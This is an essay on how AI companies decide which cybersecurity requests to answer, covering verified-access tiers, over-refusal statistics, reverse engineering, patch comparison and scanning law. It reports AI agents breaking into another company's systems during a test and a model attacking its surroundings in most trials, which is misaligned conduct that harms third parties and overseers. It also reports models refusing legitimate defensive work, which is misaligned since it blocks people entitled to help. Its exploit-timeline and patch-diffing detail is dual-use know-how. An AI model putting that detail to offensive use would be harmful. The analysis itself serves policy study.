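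Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, including evading antivirus software in tests. It prohibits these activities because they are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. For the high-risk uses, it says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. The filters can't determine either from the request, which is the main reason for checking users separately.

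### Anthropic's verified access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), revised on 6 October, describes three levels of access for users the company has checked. Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts. An earlier October version adds finding flaws in one's own source code to that list, but warns that the filters may interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic classifies reverse engineering malware as benign, so the warning suggests that the safety margin affects even work the company wants to allow.

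| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
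| Main evidence | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house testing team must show that its employer runs a serious security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application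 for Specialized Access.

Applicants must also protect their accounts, because a thief who takes over an approved account gets the same help as its owner. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and weekly replacement of the keys programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login. Red Team Access already requires this, as well as background checks and devices that the organization controls.

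Approval covers work on the user's own systems and independent bug hunting. Work for clients needs a separate approval. Some activities are prohibited at every level of approval, including extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything requested with a stated malicious intent.

Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud still apply to Anthropic. On one of Google's cloud services, they also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

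### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also answers differently depending on who is asking. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May in which a user asked for a working exploit for a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and linked to the public announcement of the flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect affected software instead, but a verified defender received the exploit.

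The next request was to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, wrote a program for the attack and tried it on a local test system. The user didn't say who owned the website. At that level of access, OpenAI relied on its earlier vetting of the user and the user's agreement to do only authorized work.

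In August 2026, OpenAI reorganized this access into two tiers of a program called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen other users' cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to perform better on some specialized tasks. This tier needs its own approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. Both individuals and organizations can apply. OpenAI checks applicants' identity, restricts and monitors what they do, and requires legal statements from them.

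### What the completion rates reveal

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Out of 1,000 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete about 15 with the filters and 20 without them, so the filters were not the main obstacle. The model's trained refusals alone were enough to stop nearly all of the other 980.

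The filters alone may still have been able to stop most of these requests. The test can't show whether they were, because the model's trained refusals were in place both times. The test also covered only advanced requests, which GPT-5.6 Sol is trained to refuse. Blue access may help much more with routine defensive work, where a filter blocks requests the model would otherwise answer.

A company can immediately switch off a filter for one account, but a trained refusal is part of the model, so OpenAI had to train a different model to remove it for specialists. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requested a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can contain login sessions. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program, and the other three versions refused. Such a program would be very useful to an attacker, so supplying it is reasonable only if the checks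 on users work.

### Changes since August

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. By default, Astra can review code for flaws but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained Astra so that it can tighten the model's refusals for users it flags as potentially high risk, which means a user's identity and past conduct can reduce their access as well as expand it.

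OpenAI then released a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest of that tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, adds that the training made it more cautious about users' intent, the evidence that Linder and colleagues set aside.

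OpenAI had a particular reason to work on scope, because earlier in the year its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later gave its models very hard tasks of the same kind and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Vetting users does not protect against this, because a user may have asked only for authorized work.

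### Evidence that companies block legitimate work

Both companies acknowledge that they refuse some legitimate requests. OpenAI said that its filters can block defensive work and that researchers had met "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for those researchers. Before Astra's release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the new limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI also warned that Astra's monitoring might interrupt long tasks that seem unrelated to security.

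Verification doesn't prevent all mistaken refusals. In July, before introducing the three levels, Anthropic wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It offered an appeal form for both. In its October rules, Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

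Outside the companies, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from the leading models, but gives no number. In OpenAI's announcement, a technology chief at the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, and the improvement may come as much from the model's greater skill as from its fewer refusals.

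OpenAI's completion rates don't measure mistaken refusals either. Refusing 98.5% of dangerous requests is a mistake only to the extent that honest people sent them, and test prompts don't come from real users. A company could measure these mistakes by sampling real refused requests and checking who sent them and why.

### Who gets left out

Verified access favours people who can document their work. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for the level that covers writing exploits, however skilled they are. Daybreak is more open to independent researchers.

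Anthropic replies that Defense Access expressly includes independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It covers confirming that a flaw is real, which is most of what someone needs to report it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), the company has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities.

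This answers much of the objection for researchers working on their own behalf, but less of it for small contractors. The hospital engineer can apply for help securing the hospital's own pumps, but a self-employed technician who does the same work for five hospitals also needs approval for client work. Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer who will sign the application for that approval, so it evidently had larger businesses in mind.

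### Companies as gatekeepers

The trade publication The Stack called Daybreak a "club" with an "inner circle", and an Axios headline described OpenAI and Anthropic as cybersecurity's "kingmakers". A penetration testing firm that can't get the best models may lose clients to one that can. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher who disagrees with that decision has no equivalent of the court that can decide a copyright dispute.

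The companies say they want to spread defensive tools widely. OpenAI made "democratizing cyber defense" the first part of its action plan on cybersecurity. *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*, a summary of OpenAI's thinking, describes objective identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrarily choosing which applicants get access.

An identity check can be objective when it only has to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The more powerful access levels require other judgments. According to Anthropic's earlier October page, the company considers the legal environment an organization works in, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and whether the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but two reviewers could easily judge them differently. Even an applicant with all the listed evidence for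 Red Team Access is not guaranteed approval.

### When attackers can use another model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't check who uses it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. If such a model can already write the exploit an attacker wants, identity checks on a company's own service delay honest users but barely affect the attacker.

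Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning. Its filters treat finding a flaw as lower risk if other models or tools can already find it. A draft scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have received a high rating in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. It would now score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

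OpenAI expects attackers to obtain capabilities like those of its own models, so it wants defenders to find and repair flaws first. The newest models may give defenders a considerable head start. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote exploits for 166 with the same tools. If a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol became downloadable, restricting many simple exploits would be pointless, but restricting the several hundred that only GPT-6 Cyber could write would still make sense. Companies therefore need to relax their restrictions as public models improve, or the checks will end up burdening only legitimate users.

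### Older criteria in the new rules

Nearly every rule in these programs has a counterpart in the older regimes.

| Current rule | Older criterion it resembles |
|---|---|
| Anthropic prohibits malware and programs that evade antivirus software | What the software does, as in the 2013 Wassenaar definition |
| Anthropic prohibits physical damage and mass destruction of data at every level | Severity of outcome, as in the biology policies |
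| Anthropic restricts finding flaws that other models would miss | Marginal contribution |
| Defense Access and Daybreak Blue cover incident response and work on flaws | Protective activity, as in the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions |
| Anthropic considers applicants' customers and legal environment | The recipient, as in American export rules |
| Anthropic wants advance approval for each test by an in-house team | Authorization, as in the copyright exemption for security testing |
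| Anthropic refuses requests with a stated malicious intent | The supplier's knowledge, as in British law on hacking tools |
| OpenAI requires legal statements from Daybreak users | Good faith, with a penalty for lying |

Prior publication matters less in these decisions than in export law. The flaw in OpenAI's React example was already public, but ordinary GPT-5.5 still refused to turn the announcement into an exploit. This fits the distinction between repeating a published fact and doing new work with it.

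The companies also apply the recipient test more broadly than export officials usually do. An exporter has to consider the destination and use of each shipment, whereas one approval from Anthropic can cover thousands of requests. Such an approval is closer to the broad licences that BIS planned in 2015 to issue to certain kinds of users. Broad approval saves time, but the company then has to watch for misuse. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it keep their data.

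### Verified identity under the four questions

An AI company can attach a user's verified identity to their account, so the system doesn't have to infer from the user's vocabulary whether they are a real professional. But the verification covers only what the company checked, and an approval from October is weak evidence of why someone wants a particular exploit in December.

A reviewer can check much of the evidence independently. Anthropic asks for links to public registers and certification directories, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The reviewer has to take the applicant's word for other parts, such as the description of an individual's work and an organization's statement about its own security controls.

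As with export recipients, faking an identity takes more effort than inventing a purpose. The account rules make approved accounts harder to steal. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys. A dishonest employee of a real testing firm would still pass every check.

Legitimate users have to do paperwork, wait, and give up some of their own and their clients' privacy. Those who don't qualify are hurt the most. In the invented camera example from the discussion of good faith, 450 of the 900 honest users and two of the 100 dishonest ones could prove that they work in security. The table applies OpenAI's rates of 1.5% for the ordinary model and 95.0% for the permissive one.

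| Who gets the permissive model | Honest users who get the exploit | Dishonest users who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | About 14 | 1 or 2 |
| Verified users only | About 434 | About 3 |
| Everyone | 855 | 95 |

In this example, verification gets help to hundreds of honest users and only about two additional dishonest ones. But nearly all of the 434 honest users who get an answer are verified. Of the 450 honest users without proof of employment, about seven get one. A company can help more of them by accepting other kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does for small testing firms, or by offering unverified users a safer alternative, such as a test that detects the flaw without exploiting it.

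Verification also doesn't establish that a user has permission to attack a particular system. An accredited tester may have a contract with one hospital but not with the one next door. A model trained to stay within the tester's stated scope will help only with the systems in that scope, but it relies on the tester to say which systems those are.

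## Reverse engineering requests: which criteria decide them

In most reverse engineering requests, the user supplies a file and asks what is in it, without attacking or even connecting to a system. The purpose may be repair, compatibility, malware analysis or finding flaws, but it may also be to copy a competitor's design or remove the check that stops a program from running without a paid licence. All of this work begins with finding the relevant part of the program, so the early requests look much the same.

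### What AI systems can do with compiled code

Analysts usually read the output of a decompiler, such as Ghidra or IDA Pro, which turns machine instructions into more readable code, often without the original names. AI agents mostly start with decompiler output too, according to the survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026).

The best models have become very good at reverse engineering. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) tested them on 19 programs written for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. The programs were compiled into 262 versions, each with six tasks, such as decoding an unknown file format or cleaning up after malware. GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 149 of the 181 versions on which it produced a result that could be counted. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 80 of 254,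 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 2 of 262. Adding protections against analysis, some of which rely on online licence checks, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six, but lowered Astra's by only 0.10.

AI agents can also find flaws without source code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents 12 components from the core of Windows, along with a disassembler and a debugger, but no hint about where to look. The agents found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. All the experiments cost $53,500 in model time, or less than $370 for each of those flaws. To prove each flaw, the agents had to crash Windows, which is usually much easier than taking control of it.

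Refusals also affected the results of Spence and colleagues. Astra has no score for 81 of the 262 versions, largely because it refused on security grounds, even though the test deliberately left out exploit writing. The 81 include all six firmware versions, where the tasks involved taking control of a device and so resembled an attack, and all 64 game versions, where the tasks involved finding hidden features. Yet Astra averaged 5.72 out of six on the malware it agreed to analyse, so its refusals did not match how dangerous the material was.

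### Five requests and their harmful twins

Each request below has a harmful twin, meaning a similar request from someone who intends to do harm.

| Request | Harmful twin | What could separate them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a function from the user's own router | The same question from someone planning to attack that model | Almost nothing | Full help |
| Identify what a malware sample does | Studying the sample in order to improve it | What the user wants the system to produce | Full help |
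| Compare a program before and after a patch | Looking for a way into machines without the patch | The patch's age, severity, and what the user wants produced | Help with analysis only |
| Remove a licence check | Using a program without paying | The copyright owner's permission, and whether anyone still sells the program | A question first |
| Turn a flaw found in a binary into a working exploit | The same exploit for use on a stranger's machine | Verified identity, authorization and severity | Verified access, or else refusal and a safer test |

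Ownership doesn't distinguish a legitimate user from an attacker in the router request, because an attacker can buy the same router or download its firmware from the manufacturer. The user's stated purpose is no more informative. A test of what the software does doesn't help either, because both users would be asking about the same function, which the manufacturer has already written. The answer therefore depends on how much harm an explanation could do and how many people need one. Explaining one function rarely adds much to an attack, and a rule against it would block repairs, teaching and most security research. The router's owner also has good reason to want to know about any factory password in the function.

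Companies may be stricter than this in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks for which verified defenders would get fewer refusals, which implies that other users were getting more.

Requiring the copyright owner's permission makes no sense for malware, because the analyst would have to ask the criminal who wrote it. Good faith is hard to judge, because an antivirus analyst and a rival malware author may both ask how a sample hides. The output the user wants is a more useful criterion. A description of what the sample steals and how to remove it mainly helps victims, while a version that antivirus software no longer recognizes mainly helps attackers.

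Anthropic makes roughly this distinction. Its filters treat reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibit developing, improving, modifying or debugging it. The bans on modifying and debugging could block legitimate work if applied literally. Analysts run malware in a debugger to see what it does, and sometimes have to disable a check that stops it from running on a test computer. A better rule would allow changes that make a sample easier to study and prohibit changes that make it more harmful or harder to detect.

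Suppose a user has found a flaw in a router's firmware and wants a program that uses it to take control of the router. An honest researcher and an attacker would need the same code, and prior publication doesn't help tell them apart because the flaw is new. Verified identity and the owner's agreement are the best evidence available of a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve most exploit writing for users they have checked. An unverified user can still get a test that shows whether the flaw is present.

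### Copyright harm and security harm

The hospital engineer may also need to bypass a licence check, for example if the program that configures the old pump won't start because the manufacturer shut down the licensing server years ago. Someone who wants a free copy of a photo editor would use the same technique.

The system could ask which program it is and what the user needs to recover, since the reply can change how it should respond. If the company that made the program still exists, the user may need only a replacement licence. If it doesn't, the system can explain how the licence check works and help get the hospital's settings out of the program. A user can lie about needing old data, but the system can look up whether the company still sells the product.

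The system may still have a legal reason not to write the program that removes the licence check. Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office in 2017 to widen the exemption for security research. They noted that the locks in question include measures that control whether a program can be installed, run or used, which can include a licence check. Even if an exemption covers the hospital, the trafficking ban still applies to whoever supplies the removal tool.

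That problem has little to do with security. Removing the photo editor's licence check costs the seller some money but doesn't help anyone break into a stranger's computer. An exploit for open-source server software may endanger thousands of organizations without infringing anyone's copyright. Felten and Halderman wanted the circumvention law kept "narrowly focused on copyright infringement" and out of security research policy.

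An AI company can keep copyright questions out of its cybersecurity filters, as Anthropic does with game modding and cheating. A separate copyright policy could tolerate more mistakes, since a court can usually compensate a seller for lost sales. But some locks protect people's safety, such as one that stops strangers from changing a drug pump's dose limits. A request to remove such a lock belongs under the security rules, whoever owns the copyright, because a patient could get hurt.

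### Two requests on the five-dimension framework

The table lists grades for two of the requests, using the levels that Linder and colleagues defined. These grades are judgments, and another expert might change some of them.

| Dimension | Patch comparison | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner |
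| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |

Linder and colleagues rated searching a codebase for flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack and writing exploits for those flaws as a meaningful one. The first row follows their examples. Both requests have moderate benefit because each concerns a single flaw. Even comparing the binaries is uncommon, because most administrators install patches without doing so.

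Linder and colleagues give decisions for both combinations of grades. Their permissive sample policy would allow both requests and the other two would disallow both, so none of the three treats analysing the patch differently from writing the exploit. The patch comparison has the same grades as one of their examples, a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about certain addresses.

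Small changes in the grades can change which requests are allowed. If defenders made both requests quite often and benefited significantly from the answers, the middle policy would allow even the exploit. A company that wants to treat analysis and exploits differently therefore needs a policy that gives more weight to how much of the attack the answer performs.

The older rules also differ on this point. Germany's law on hacking tools comes closest to separating the two requests, because it covers programs but not most explanations, and it allows exploits for authorized tests. American export controls do nearly the opposite. They may require a licence for a confidential explanation of exploit development but not for a finished exploit, and they exempt reverse engineering tools. The copyright exemption allows researchers to do both kinds of work in good faith.

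### Why a working exploit is a better place for the line

A rule against explaining compiled code would be hard to apply, because almost any accurate explanation can reveal a weakness. If a function copies a message without checking its length, the system should mention the missing check to an engineer who asks what the function does. The system can't detect such a flaw before reading the code, and hiding it would leave the owner with an inaccurate explanation and an unsafe device.

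A working exploit is easier to recognize than an explanation of a flaw, because a company can run it in an isolated environment and see whether it takes control of the program. It is also closer to the harm. Someone who understands a flaw may still need considerable skill to exploit it, while someone with a reliable exploit may only have to run it. Far fewer honest users need exploits than explanations, so a mistake in the rule blocks less legitimate work.

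The main objection is that finding the flaw may be the hard part. If so, a system that explains the flaw has already given an attacker most of what they lack, and another model can write the exploit. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this. Each of the three open-weight models they tested found between 13 and 19 distinct flaws, while the leading closed models found between 25 and 116. An attacker who can use only open-weight models would therefore gain a lot from a better model's analysis.

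Anthropic's restriction on finding flaws that other models would miss partly answers this objection. The restriction makes more sense for a long search through a popular operating system than for a question about one function. Anthropic can tell the two apart because in a long search the user names no particular function and the agent works for hours. A rule could restrict such searches and still let people ask what a piece of code does and whether it is safe.

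### The patch comparison as a test of that line

Asking for a patch comparison is asking for analysis, but the result can reveal a flaw that is still present on other people's unpatched machines. The analyst matches each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one, picks out the functions that changed, and looks for an added safety check, since the lack of that check in the old version is the flaw. Kim and colleagues built an AI system that does this for Windows updates and used it, with human review, to compile a list of 228 fixed flaws.

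Defenders need such comparisons because manufacturers don't always explain what a patch does. *StriderSPD* (2026), a paper on detecting security patches, calls comparing the binaries the only way to determine whether a patch to closed-source software fixes a vulnerability. A manufacturer can also tell its customers, but a hospital deciding whether to take its pumps out of service for an urgent update may want to check the manufacturer's account.

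Attackers can use the same information during the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes known flaws as in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones, because the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug".

Less capable systems don't always find the flaw that a patch fixes. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 the old and new versions of Linux programs, with no web access and no description of the fixes. It located the relevant change in 10 of 20 security updates. In six of the failures, the comparison software had left out the right function or ranked it too low before passing anything to the model. They instructed the agent not to write attack code, and its tests of the old programs produced no crashes.

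Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, 21 patches for the Windows kernel and asked it for exploits. The model had decompiled code and public information about the flaws but no source code, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model could crash Windows using 18 of the flaws and built eight exploits. The first proof of concept took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit about 5.7 hours, and each exploit cost roughly $2,000 on average. All eight gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

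A Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices an organization manages. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update. With Firefox, the first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before ordinary users could install the release containing the fix.

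These results weaken the case for drawing the line at building an exploit, but don't defeat it. Mythos Preview could crash Windows with at least ten flaws that did not lead to a full exploit, so understanding a flaw was still different from taking control of a machine. The difference is shrinking, though. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Anthropic also found that, with safeguards off, its public models could build some exploits from patches, which is a reason to keep safeguards on that step.

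A sensible compromise is for the AI system to explain the fix but withhold the input that triggers the flaw if the flaw is serious and the patch is new. The system can look up when a public update was released, and a user can't easily fake that date. But a patch's age is a poor guide for equipment that nobody updates. A ten-year-old patch may describe a flaw that is still present in a hospital's pumps. It may also help a user find the same mistake in another manufacturer's product, where nobody has fixed it, and the user should then report the flaw to that manufacturer.

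### A draft rule

The following rule is an inference from the five cases, and its 30-day limit is a guess. No company or government has adopted the rule.

1. Explain what a program or any part of it does, including malware, and point out flaws in the part the user asks about. Keep long, open-ended searches for unknown flaws in widely used products for verified users.
2. Explain what a security update fixed and how to recognize machines that lack it. If the flaw is serious and the update is less than 30 days old, give the input that triggers the flaw only to verified users.
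3. Before helping with a licence check, ask what the user needs to keep working and find out whether the seller still supports the product. Decide the request under the copyright policy unless removing the check could endanger people.
4. Prove a flaw with the least powerful test that will do. Write a working exploit only for a verified user whose approval covers the target.
5. Refuse to make malware more harmful or harder to detect. Refuse to help attack a device if the conversation shows that its owner hasn't agreed.

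The rule will help some attackers. For the camera with the factory password, the explanation alone is enough to get in. A more skilled attacker could ask about a popular router one function at a time, learn of a flaw, and have an open-weight model write the exploit. After 30 days, an attacker could get the trigger for a flaw in pumps that will never receive the update. A dishonest employee of a real testing firm could name an approved target and use the exploit elsewhere.

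It will also turn away people who deserve help. An independent researcher may need a working exploit to convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real, but be unable to get the level of access needed to produce one. A small company's only administrator may need the trigger for a week-old flaw to check that the firewall blocks it. A technician hired to search an old but widely used controller for flaws would have to get verified first, even if its maker has gone out of business and nobody else will look.

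## Network scanning requests: which criteria decide them

Authorization is the main criterion for scanning requests, although it had little bearing on whether to explain firmware. A scan sends messages to working machines, which may belong to someone who never agreed to receive them. A user who asks about a router's firmware can provide a copy of it, so nobody else's equipment is involved.

### What a scan reveals and disturbs

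A scan first finds which addresses and ports reply. A second round of messages can then probe each service, and many return the name and version of their software. A hospital engineer can use the results to find a forgotten pump that still runs old firmware, while an intruder can look up the same version numbers in public lists of known flaws.

*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) explains that equipment in the middle of a network often affects replies to the first round of scanning, so a reply shows only that a service may be there. Checking only the usual ports also misses many services, since just 3% of ordinary web services run on port 80, the one assigned to them.

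Alex Halderman, who had earlier found the flaws in Sony BMG's music CDs, helped create ZMap, a free scanner released in 2013. ZMap can send 1.488 million probes a second over a gigabit connection, fast enough to try one port on all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still widely used addressing system, in about 48 minutes. It scans the addresses in a scrambled order, so a university with 65,536 of them would receive about 23 probes a second throughout the scan.

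Most machines can cope with that, but fragile equipment may not. Even a harmless scan can create work. Durumeric and colleagues warn that some connections to a remote-login service appear in the target's records as failed logins, which may lead an administrator to look for an intruder.

### The law on scanning without permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, part of a legal treatise by the digital rights group EFF. Checking whether a port is open may not count as access.

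A federal court in Georgia considered a port scan in *Moulton v. VC3* (2000). Scott Moulton maintained computers for a county's emergency call centre and had to connect its network to a city police department's. He worried that the connection would endanger the centre's server, and scanned the city's servers without asking the county or the police. VC3, which had set up the city's servers, noticed the scan. The county ended its relationship with Moulton, and state police arrested him for attempted computer trespass.

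Moulton sued VC3 for defamation, and VC3 countersued under the federal statute and a Georgia one. According to Samson, in *Scott Moulton and Network Installation Computer Services, Inc. v. VC3*, the court dismissed all the claims. It found any slowdown "negligible at best" and held that damage meant an impairment of the network. The Register reported that VC3 had conceded that the scan did no direct harm but argued that the time spent investigating was a form of damage, an argument the court rejected.

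The court decided only that Moulton's scan had caused no damage of the kind the statute required. It didn't find that he had permission, so the case doesn't prove that port scanning is legal, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Congress later added a definition of loss to the statute that includes the cost of responding to an offence, so the ruling on investigation costs is a weaker guide today. By the time Moulton won on the damage question, he had also been arrested and lost a client.

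The Supreme Court also addressed authorization in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a police database that he was entitled to use, but for an improper purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the improper purpose did not make the search a federal crime. The court asked whether the gates were up or down. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes its reasoning that "one either can or cannot access a computer system". Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) notes that the same test applies to people with no authorization and to those who exceed their authorization.

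On this test, a web server that answers everyone looks like an open gate, and a login page looks like a closed one. A scan that only records which machines reply probably doesn't pass a closed gate, while trying the factory password on a stranger's camera is an attempt to pass one. But the court wasn't deciding a scanning case, and it left undecided whether a written prohibition can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Good motives also don't make access authorized, which is why the Justice Department needed a separate policy to spare good-faith researchers from prosecution.

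State laws can differ. After the *Moulton* decision, someone pointed out on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list that California law counts an owner's reasonable spending on checking whether a system has been altered or damaged. VC3's argument about investigation costs might have succeeded there if the scan itself broke California law.

An AI company can't give users a simple legal answer that holds everywhere, but it can set its own rule. The safest rule for users is to require permission for a scan, because Moulton's trouble began when VC3 asked the city police and the county whether they had authorized his.

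### The customs of Internet-wide research

Researchers who scan the whole Internet can't ask every owner first. They have developed customs that partly replace permission.

Durumeric and colleagues recommend that researchers first check whether an existing dataset would answer their question and, if not, scan no more often, widely or quickly than the research needs. At 10,000 probes a second, a scan of one port on every IPv4 address takes about five days, and a university with 65,536 addresses receives only about one probe every seven seconds. Durumeric and colleagues also advise researchers to test the scanner on their own machines, warn their local network staff, and report serious flaws they find.

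Other customs let the people being scanned find out what is happening and object. The scanning machine should have a name and a web page that explain the project and say how to reach the team. Owners should have a simple way to opt out.

Opt-outs also raise the problem of authorization, because researchers have to decide whether the person asking them to stop scanning has authority over those addresses. The ZMap team found that it had to verify such requests. It also lets them expire after one or two years because addresses change hands. Most owners don't ask again. A letter permitting a scan can also go out of date when addresses change hands.

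*Clusters in the Expanse* (2018), a study of the newer IPv6 addressing system, followed similar customs: an internal approval process, a limited scanning rate, a list of excluded networks, and dedicated machines with informative names and contact details. In six months of scanning, the team received four emails, all asking for more information. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the other owners consented, because most may not have noticed the scans.

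These customs are voluntary. Durumeric and colleagues call them good practices for most research and warn against treating them as requirements or as proof that a study is ethical. A team that tracks a criminal group, for example, may have good reason to hide its identity and ignore the group's opt-out request.

Researchers also send only a small part of the traffic. In early 2024, ZMap sent about 35% of Internet-wide TCP scanning traffic, the most common kind, but none of the 100 networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. Most of it came from security companies and cloud providers. Two families of malware that take over household devices have also incorporated ZMap, so a person's choice of scanner is weak evidence of why they are scanning.

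### Five requests

The table's third column covers requests for an explanation or for a command the user will run. The fourth covers requests for the AI system to run the scan as an agent.

| Request | What mainly decides it | If the user runs the scan | If the AI system runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan my home network | Low severity, and how common the request is | Full help | Yes, with gentle settings |
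| Scan a client's network, with a permission letter pasted in | Authorization | Full help | After the client confirms |
| Survey the whole Internet for research | Conduct and verified identity | Help that includes the research customs | Only for a verified team that follows them |
| Scan a named organization, with no permission mentioned | Authorization | General help and a question about permission | Only with evidence of permission |
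| Scan, then attack whatever turns up | Severity, and the lack of any agreed target | Refuse | Refuse |

Millions of people have a good reason to list the devices on their home network, such as checking whether a neighbour is using the Wi-Fi. Explaining how to do this adds almost nothing to what is in a scanner's manual. Requiring proof of ownership would inconvenience nearly all of these people and stop very few intruders.

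The client request is the clearest example of why authorization matters. A paid tester and an intruder may send the same probes to the same addresses, and both may be competent and careful. The client's agreement can distinguish them, but the scan's function and severity can't.

An AI company can better judge the research request by whether the team limits its scan rate, identifies itself and accepts opt-outs. The company can check all three before the scan begins. Authorization doesn't help, because no researcher could get permission from every owner. Requiring it would end a method that Durumeric and colleagues found in 307 research papers.

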